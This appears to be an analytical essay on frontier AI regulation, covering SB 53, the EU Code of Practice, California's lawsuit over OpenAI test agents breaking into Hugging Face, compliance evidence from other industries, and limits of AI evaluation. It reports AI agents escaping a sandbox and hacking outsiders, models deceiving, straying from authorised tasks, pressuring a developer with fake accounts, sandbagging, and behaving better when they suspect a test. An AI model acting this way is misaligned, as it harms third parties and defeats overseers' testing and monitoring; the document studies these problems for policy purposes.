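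The Code of Practice, whose safety chapter OpenAI signed, is much clearer, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches and the theft of model weights. But neither a voluntary code nor the European Commission's reporting template for these models can change the Act's definition. A company that has not signed the code, such as Meta, could argue that it only has to do what the Act requires. The Commission has drafted guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but Freshfields, another law firm, notes that it applies only to high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and not to the reporting duty on makers of general-purpose models.

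The European rules worked better than California's in the break-in, since a regulator received a report. But OpenAI had also told the public, so it's hard to know how much the legal duty contributed to that report. The EU's rules will be tested when a company has an incident it would rather keep quiet.

### The response in California

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposed wording, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require companies to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI's agents had done much the same to Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, notes that no other major AI company had yet called for changes to the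 law.

The word "could" improves on SB 53 because a company would not have to wait for an injury. But the proposal is limited to harm to third parties, so it might leave out agents that attack only their own developer's computers, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger security rules inside companies. Under the wording Engadget quotes, companies would also watch for dangerous conduct, which is different from having to report it to the state.

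The bills Governor Newsom signed on 9 September dealt with auditors instead. State Senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813 and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Despite that headline, neither law requires an AI company to have an audit. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out what they do:

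- **AB 1405** requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from January 2029. Auditors may not check their own earlier work or have an interest that would impair their objectivity, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years.
- **SB 813** creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors, called independent verification organisations, whose credentials the state recognises.

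These rules could make audits more trustworthy, and they may help companies that need an audit under Illinois law. But California doesn't require frontier developers to get an audit. As Mondaq describes them, the rules also don't change SB 53's definition of an incident.

One of the two laws lets an audit help reduce a company's liability for harm. That gives companies a reason to pay for audits voluntarily, but it could also recreate the problem Edelman found in employment law unless judges ask what the auditor examined.

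On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also set up an expert group to recommend improvements to the state's AI safety laws. The order raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies and of developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' computers without permission. The second is that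 the testing was a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a whole community.

Beyond its claims about Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that its models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's office called the July attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous.

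News reports of the 31-page complaint mention no claim under SB 53. The lack of an incident-reporting claim isn't surprising, since another state office had already said that no report was due. Bonta could perhaps have used SB 53's rules against misleading statements or departing from a published framework, but he would have had to connect OpenAI's statements or conduct to the law's narrow definition of a catastrophe. The Unfair Competition Law, by contrast, applies to misleading statements of any kind.

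The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as a violation, or $1.75 million if it counted each of the 700 agents. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is also asking for any profits OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and for court orders requiring monitoring and secure test environments. For a company of OpenAI's size, the orders could matter much more than the penalties, because they would impose specific precautions, whereas SB 53 lets each company choose its own.

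OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed break-ins by their own agents, which supports OpenAI's point that the problem is common. A court could still find that OpenAI took too little care, but none has yet ruled on any of the claims.

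### What the case means for the three views

The sceptics can fairly say that SB 53 contributed almost nothing. Hugging Face caught the intruders with its own defences, as advocates of resilience recommend, and the state sued under general laws. But those laws already applied in July, when the prospect of being sued under them did not stop OpenAI from running the test as it did. The lawsuit also differs from the kind Weil has in mind, in which a company pays its victims for the harm, because the plaintiff is the state and it mainly wants to change what OpenAI does.

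The case for verification is stronger, because most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from outsiders who read the transcripts. Those outsiders needed OpenAI's permission, so they could not examine what the company knew in May or why it carried on. METR has since called for independent investigations in which researchers could interview staff and run the models themselves, according to The Decoder. A law could give investigators that access even if the company objected.

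Giving evaluators access to the company wouldn't by itself have contained the agents. AI Central, a newsletter sceptical of the new proposals, argues that the remedies companies and legislators proposed in September addressed organisation and paperwork rather than the engineering mistakes behind the break-in. It quotes Dan Guido, a security researcher, who called the episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off." This criticism seems right about an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own framework, but it applies less to an evaluator who works inside the company and can ask why a test of hacking ability has a route to the internet.

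People who want limits on development can point out that the damage happened before release, during a test meant to find out how dangerous the models were. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would have come too late. However, the break-in doesn't fit their argument that a safety rule would have nothing useful to require, because better isolation and a quicker response to the warnings in May would probably have helped. OpenAI says it has since built more isolated test environments. It is less clear whether such precautions will hold against much more capable agents, and an escape from a flawed sandbox is weak evidence of how a good one would perform.

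One break-in also can't show how often such events happen, or whether SB 53 has made companies more careful in ways nobody can see. This case is unusual because the victim noticed the attack and the developer admitted responsibility. A company that found the same behaviour on its own computers, with no outside victim, might never mention it. California's yearly summaries of incidents will cover only events that meet SB 53's definition, so they could list no incidents for a year with several break-ins like this one.

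## Whether compliance duties change what companies do

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and its main duties apply to only a handful of companies. Older rules in other industries cover thousands of factories and employers, so researchers can compare firms that faced a duty with similar firms that didn't. Some of those rules changed what firms did, while others had little visible effect. The differences between them help in judging the AI laws.

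### Inspectors who turn up

Safety inspectors in California randomly choose some of the workplaces they visit. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces chosen this way with 409 similar ones that weren't. Injury rates fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The inspected firms showed no sign of losing sales or jobs, or of being more likely to close.

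The estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could plausibly have been as small as 2 per cent. The researchers also didn't know the full list from which inspectors had drawn their random sample, so they had to build their own comparison group. The US Department of Labor's review of the study, also titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, therefore treats it as nonexperimental and rates its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate".

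The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by lottery. It covered 13,251 hazardous workplaces between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that the workplaces picked had 3 per cent fewer serious injuries over the next few years than those not picked. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 per cent of the time, so the foundation calls the result highly suggestive rather than strong. The estimate probably understates the effect of inspections, because inspectors never reached about a fifth of the workplaces picked and later visited about a quarter of the others.

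*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) gives a larger estimate for the same programme, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9 per cent. An inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so it spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 per serious injury prevented, depending on which estimate is right. That seems like good value, although the effect on any one workplace was modest.

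### Auditors who report what the client wants

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor. Auditors needed a certificate, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose the certificate for filing a false report. Yet a plant could reportedly buy an audit for as little as $200, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors probably never took them.

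Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate that covered the cost of doing the work properly.
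- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, without warning.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit. The pattern was especially clear for particles in boiler smoke. Auditors reported 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it. When the engineers measured, they found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

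Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

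The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Some false reporting continued. More truthful audits might also have achieved little under a regulator that ignored them, but Gujarat's regulator was willing to act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

The Gujarat experiment gives a reason to worry about the audits that Illinois will require of AI companies. The Illinois law has rules on auditor independence, but an auditor that hopes to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's safeguards had not removed that incentive either.

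### A duty to make a plan

The closest precedent for SB 53 is probably a group of pollution laws that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. They required each factory to review its own production and write goals and procedures for reducing its use or release of toxic chemicals, but didn't specify how much pollution to cut or what equipment to install. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants under these laws with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source.

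This is the best evidence that a process rule can change conduct even when the company writes its own plan. It is weaker than the Gujarat evidence, because states chose whether to pass these laws, and the ones that did may have differed in other ways. The plants also reported their own releases, and only if they were above certain thresholds. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds of a chemical, a plant that goes from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 has cut by 2 per cent, but the official total falls by the whole 10,100. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research grant behind Bennear's study, describes a companion paper that found that up to 40 per cent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts might come from plants dropping below the thresholds.

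Reports can mislead in the other direction too. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* notes that when regulators get better at monitoring, reported releases could rise or fall, depending on whether the regulators can verify them. Similarly, a rise in the incidents AI companies report may reflect more honest reporting rather than more incidents.

According to the EPA grant report, a planning rule is also likely to be more cost-effective than an ordinary one when firms differ a great deal, when the risk is hard to measure, when a regulator would need a lot of information to write detailed rules, and when nobody is sure how large the risk is. Most of these conditions fit frontier AI well, which is a good argument for the approach California took. But when a risk is hard to measure, it is also hard to find out whether the plans are working. This was less of a problem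 for Bennear, who could count pounds of chemicals.

Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reviewed several studies of this kind. They concluded that planning rules deserve wider use but are unlikely to be "significant or reliable enough" to be the main form of environmental protection. They describe Robert Kagan's research on paper mills in four countries, whose managers ranged from "true believers", who looked for ways to do more than the law asked, to "environmental laggards", who resisted even their basic duties. A duty to plan should help most with the companies between these extremes. It presumably does little at either end, because the believers already plan and the laggards will write a plan only to have one on file.

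### A law that let employers decide whether it applied

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The employer must have the software audited every year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and tell applicants that it uses the software. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students spent up to half an hour per employer looking for the audits and notices, as a determined job seeker might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice.

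The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. The employer decides whether it meets any of these conditions. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and no outsider could check. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing audit might mean a breach, an exemption or an employer that doesn't use such software.

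Employers also had a reason not to publish a bad result. The audits divide the rate at which the software favours each group by the rate for the most favoured group, and American employers usually treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 permits such a result, but a rejected applicant could use it in a discrimination lawsuit. Losing that lawsuit could cost an employer far more than the fine for not publishing, which is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market would score below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it.

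The city did little to change this calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review by the New York State Comptroller, who called enforcement "ineffective". City officials had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

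The law did change some conduct. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York, although nobody knows whether the people who took over the decisions were fairer than the software.

### Passing the test and failing the purpose

Volkswagen's diesel cars met a strict American limit on nitrogen oxides in regulators' laboratory tests, which followed a fixed driving routine. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected the routine and ran the pollution controls properly only while it lasted. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board. The company admitted in 2015 that about 11 million vehicles worldwide contained the software, and it has since paid tens of billions of dollars in penalties and compensation.

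Volkswagen's cheating was fraud rather than symbolic compliance, and it happened under an outcome rule with a precise numerical limit and heavy penalties. Volkswagen could cheat because it knew exactly what a test would look like. The engineers in Gujarat avoided this weakness by arriving unannounced, and the researchers in West Virginia did so by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

The successful rules had results that could be counted, such as injuries, smoke or pounds of chemicals. Researchers can show that a rule worked only where they can measure the result, so studies like these would miss a planning rule that prevented one rare disaster. But measurements also help while a rule is in force, and SB 53 provides none like these. Regulators can use them to decide which plants to visit, and companies know that somebody will notice poor results.

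SB 53's coverage rule is much better than that of New York's hiring law. It depends on training compute and revenue, so a large developer can't escape it by redescribing how it uses its software. But a covered company still has discretion, because it sets its own risk thresholds and judges whether it has to report an incident.

### Promises to the White House

Before the state laws, AI companies made public promises that nobody could enforce. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence that each company had kept its promises by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored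 highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent.

The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, with eleven scoring zero. The paper gives the average as both 17 per cent and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits its scores for individual companies.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish evidence, and companies have good reasons not to describe publicly how to get at a valuable file. High scores can also be misleading. Companies that made no audio or images automatically passed the questions about watermarking them, which raised the average for that commitment to 92 per cent. Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording that left it unclear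 what some commitments required.

We also can't tell from the scores what the promises changed. Every company reported what its models could do, but Wang and colleagues point out that companies have a commercial reason to do this anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Anthropic said it had a programme for detecting insider threats. These look more like real changes, but nobody recorded what the companies were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies that make such commitments report within months on what they did and whether they would have done it anyway. SB 53 partly meets the first part of that recommendation.

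### One company, two safety policies

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023, and the company presents it as its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law. Anthropic now also has a separate compliance framework, which it wrote for SB 53. OpenAI likewise has both its older Preparedness Framework and a governance framework that it published to match the three state laws.

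In both cases the law clearly caused the second document, but it is much harder to tell whether it changed anything else. Suppose a company intends to run twelve safety tests on each new model but isn't certain it can always finish four of them in time. If a missed test could bring a fine of $1 million, its lawyers will probably put eight in the binding document and leave all twelve in the voluntary one. The state can then enforce only eight of the twelve promises. This is an improvement if the company would otherwise have skipped some of those eight. But if the company would have kept all twelve promises without the law, and now treats the other four as optional, the law has made things slightly worse.

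Anthropic's change to its voluntary policy suggests that the division matters. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, the company dropped from the policy its promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It said the promise made little sense for one company while its competitors pressed ahead. SB 53 did not prevent this change, and it lets a company rewrite even its binding framework.

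### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In the same month, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and rated it as its first with "high" capability in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it pursued aims its developers didn't intend, and that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing it without them.

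OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said its framework's wording was ambiguous, and it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It didn't think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that ability.

SB 53 made a difference here, because a year earlier the same complaint would have been only about a broken promise. But the law didn't stop the release, and the ambiguity helped OpenAI, as critics of self-written frameworks would expect. No public ruling seems to have settled who was right, and California's November lawsuit, which apparently makes no claim under SB 53, is unlikely to settle it either. OpenAI's lawyers may have drafted later versions more carefully as a result, but careful drafting could make a promise either clearer or easier to escape.

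### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI gave up something more valuable in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

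This is evidence against the strongest form of the sceptics' theory. If OpenAI's safety work were only ceremonial, the company would have reported the bad test result and released the model anyway. Instead, the tests affected whether it released the model, which is the most commercially important decision an AI company makes. OpenAI still took a commercial loss, though a limited one, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

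It is less clear that the law had much influence on the decision. No state law sets a standard for alignment, and nobody has reported that an official asked OpenAI to hold the model back. SB 53 could have contributed indirectly, because releasing a model in breach of a published framework now carries a legal risk. But OpenAI's agents had broken into another company two months earlier, and a second embarrassment would have hurt the company with or without SB 53. Businesses are also reluctant to buy an agent that strays from its task. General law may have mattered more than the AI statute, since the company could expect lawsuits over any further harm. All these motives favored holding the model back, so outsiders cannot tell from the decision which was strongest.

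### Why nobody can yet isolate SB 53's effect

No published study appears to have separated the effect of SB 53 from everything else that happened to AI companies in 2026. Comparing their conduct before and after January, when the law took effect, wouldn't isolate its effect, because the EU's duties for most of the same companies had begun five months earlier, and the break-in followed in July and the White House accord in September. AI also became much more capable over the year, which would have given a careful company reason to add precautions even without the law.

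The law's effects also have no clear starting date. Companies knew by autumn 2025 what the law would require, and several already published frameworks. A company that improved its framework in November 2025 might have been preparing for the law or carrying out earlier plans.

The California inspection studies solved this kind of problem with a comparison group, but SB 53 leaves very few companies to compare. Its main duties cover nearly every American company that trains the largest models, and they took effect for all of them on the same day. Developers just under the $500 million revenue line would be the natural comparison, but there are hardly any, and they differ from OpenAI in many other ways. Chinese developers face different laws and markets.

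Serious incidents are rare, so even with a good comparison group there would be few to count. Suppose there are five large developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of a serious incident in a given year, and the law cuts that chance to 5 per cent. The chance of a year with no incidents would then be 77 per cent with the law and 59 per cent without it. One year without incidents would be weak evidence of whether the law had worked, even though it had halved each developer's risk. The federal inspection lottery covered more than 13,000 workplaces over ten years, and its main result still fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

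Researchers could measure precautions instead, such as how many tests a company runs or how long it waits before using a model internally. But companies share much of that information only with the state, if they share it at all.

The paired safety policies may offer a better comparison. A researcher could list the promises in each company's binding and voluntary documents, then track for several years which ones the company keeps, weakens or drops. Competition, public anger and advances in AI would affect both lists, so if the binding promises lasted longer, the law would be a likely reason. The comparison would somewhat overstate the law's effect, because each company chooses which promises to make binding and will tend to pick those it already expects to keep.

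## Whether safety can be tested and audited well enough to enforce a standard

The rules that worked in other industries relied on things an inspector could measure, such as injuries or smoke. For dangerous machines, engineers usually decide what to measure and how much to allow, and record this in a technical standard. Legislators have no such standard for frontier AI, and it isn't obvious that anyone could write one soon.

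### How a standard gives a law its content

EU law requires a pressure vessel, such as a tank of compressed gas, to be strong enough for its foreseeable use, but it doesn't say how thick the steel must be. That figure comes from a technical standard, and a manufacturer that follows the standard can presume it has met the law. For a simple cylinder, the calculation starts from a formula that engineering students learn early:

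stress in the wall = pressure × radius ÷ wall thickness

A tank with a radius of half a metre and a wall 10 millimetres thick, holding gas at 2 megapascals (about 20 times atmospheric pressure), has a stress of 100 megapascals in its wall. If the steel breaks at 480 megapascals, the main American code divides that by 3.5 as a safety margin and allows about 137, so the tank passes. With a 7-millimetre wall, the stress would be 143 megapascals and the tank would fail. The manufacturer then fills the finished tank with water and raises the pressure to 1.3 times the working maximum while an inspector watches. Aircraft makers test wings in a similar way, and the wings must carry one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service.

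Inspectors can enforce numerical standards for tanks because the quantities they measure affect the danger in physically predictable ways. An engineer can calculate how much strength a thicker wall adds, two inspectors with the same gauge get the same reading, and a tank behaves the same whether or not somebody is testing it.

Developers of frontier AI also measure a great deal, but nobody has an equivalent of the stress formula. If a model answers 80 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, no calculation can turn that score into the chance that somebody will use the model to make a pathogen. Test scores only loosely indicate how well a model does real work, even in programming, where software can check many answers automatically. Research listed in METR's *Notes* found that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench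 Verified, a programming benchmark.

### Process standards and "the state of the art"

Drafters who can't specify a result can still require a procedure. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work, including policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under the standard. Certification means an outside auditor found the management system in place, but the standard sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.

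Drafters also use phrases such as "state of the art", which tie a company's duty to the best methods available at the time. This keeps the standard current in a field where a list of approved tests would be out of date within a year or two, and it lets a regulator act against a company whose tests are plainly worse than its rivals'. But if the best available test misses the danger, a company can meet the standard and still release a dangerous model.

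Writing a more definite standard is slow, as the European Union has found with much more ordinary AI. In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's main standards bodies, for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. As with pressure vessels, a company that followed one of these "harmonised" standards could presume it had met the matching legal duty. The Commission wanted the standards by April 2025, but none of the main ones was finished by then. The committees work by consensus and had to agree on matters that no earlier standard had settled, such as how to manage risks to people's fundamental rights.

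In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules, largely because the standards weren't ready. The rules for uses such as hiring and lending will now apply from December 2027 rather than August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned. The delay spares companies from guessing what the law requires, but a rejected job applicant has to wait another 16 months for protections the legislature had already passed. And hiring software is easier to audit than a frontier model, because it makes thousands of similar decisions that an auditor can count and compare.

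### What the Code of Practice asks for

No harmonised standard exists for the largest general-purpose models, so the EU's Code of Practice fills the gap for now. A company that signs its safety chapter goes through roughly the same steps for each new model:

1. It identifies the systemic risks the model could pose.
2. It analyses each one by testing the model, working out how harm could come about, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
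3. It compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. These include tiers, usually defined by what a model can do, and a safety margin.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards, restricts the model or holds it back.
5. It sends the European AI Office a report explaining its reasons, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

An outsider with access to the company's records could check much of this. The records should show whether the tests took place before the release and used the right version of the model, and whether anyone estimated the likelihood of each harm. The Code also requires that other researchers be able to reproduce the tests, and that testers try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would. Experts might disagree about whether a company had tried hard enough, but they would have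 a specific standard to judge it against.

The weak point is that each company sets its own criteria, as if each manufacturer of gas tanks chose its own safety margin. An auditor could confirm that a model fell below the company's threshold without learning whether the threshold was in the right place. The exemption from outside evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models has a similar flaw, because an outside evaluator would be useful for judging whether a model is similarly safe or safer.

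The EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, so the AI Office doesn't have to rely on what the company reports. This would catch a company that had tested carelessly or misreported its results. But the experts would have much the same tests as the company and would be just as unsure what the scores meant.

### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a gas tank, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being inspected. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

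Considering the possibility is different from being sure of it, and a model that suspects a test may behave just as it would otherwise. But the suspicion makes a pass mark hard to interpret. Suppose a law allowed the release of a model only if it misbehaved in at most 1 per cent of test scenarios. Suppose also, to invent some figures, that a model misbehaves in 0.5 per cent of scenarios when it suspects a test and in 10 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test 96 per cent of the time, the overall result will be:

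0.96 × 0.5% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.88%

The model passes. In ordinary use, if it seldom suspects a test, it will misbehave nearly ten times as often as the law allows.

An evaluator could count only the scenarios in which the model showed no suspicion of being tested, but would need about 300 of them without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 per cent. If only 4 per cent of scenarios qualify, that means running about 7,500, and the 300 that qualify may be unusual in other ways. The evaluator also has to know when the model suspected a test, and the model's output doesn't always show this.

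Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states, to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but does not say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the results. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to influence a substantive choice, up from 36 per cent for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A regulator would need that estimate most, because without it nobody can correct the test score for the model's awareness.

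XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during an AISI evaluation, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improved score came from better training or from the models' greater awareness that they were being evaluated. If AISI and Anthropic can't settle this, a court would struggle to decide whether a company had met a numerical standard for good behaviour.

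More realistic tests would help. In a study that METR published in November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents investigate 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. Better design could fix those faults. But a fully convincing test may need real websites and real people, and evaluations run by both AISI and OpenAI have already affected outsiders who never agreed to take part.

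A model might also do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as described in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, a misaligned model might hide an ability so that it is more likely to be released or less closely monitored. A person could also instruct a model to underperform, which would be similar to Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests.

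Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions on ordinary roads. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in use, typically by having a second model review the first one's actions and written reasoning. AISI's tests indicate that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### What it costs to measure a real outcome

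An evaluator could partly avoid these problems by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. For biological weapons, one important question is whether AI lets untrained people do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the largest trial of this so far. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from scratch. Half could use only the internet. The others could also use the mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

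The trial ran from June to August 2025, and *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reported the results the following February. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent of people (about four) completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent (about five) in the internet group. The AI group did better at four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time. The models may have helped a little, but nearly all the novices in the AI group still failed to complete the core tasks.

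The same paper notes that frontier models outperformed experts on written benchmarks of planning and troubleshooting laboratory work. A rule based on those benchmarks might have classed the models as dangerous in the hands of novices, although the trial found that they gave novices no significant benefit. Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of prediction) and led several of them to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

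That makes the trial valuable, but a regulator couldn't use one like it to decide on each release. The groups were too small to rule out a worrying effect. A trial with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had. The trial also took eight months to produce results, and by then companies had released newer models that nobody had tested in this way.

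Righetti would run such trials every six months, separately from product releases, and use them to find out which cheaper benchmarks predict what people can do. This seems the most promising route to something like the stress formula, at least for biology. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, another version of the post, identifies a shortage of skilled people, especially in operations, as a bigger obstacle than money. It also warns that trials for many other critical threats will be much harder to design. Nobody could run such a trial for a model escaping human control.

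Ordinary testing is also under strain. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with fast development and sharply rising computing costs just as models' abilities become harder to measure. A law that required more tests without providing for more testers could make testing shallower.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Some risks depend on activity across a whole company, and testing one model won't reveal them. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, at Anthropic's invitation, METR investigated how far AI was speeding up the company's AI research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the investigators saw data on training and computing power, as well as results for unreleased models. They also held about 15 interviews with staff, on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones.

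METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The investigators were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason. They attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the company's use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. In informal polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and because an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

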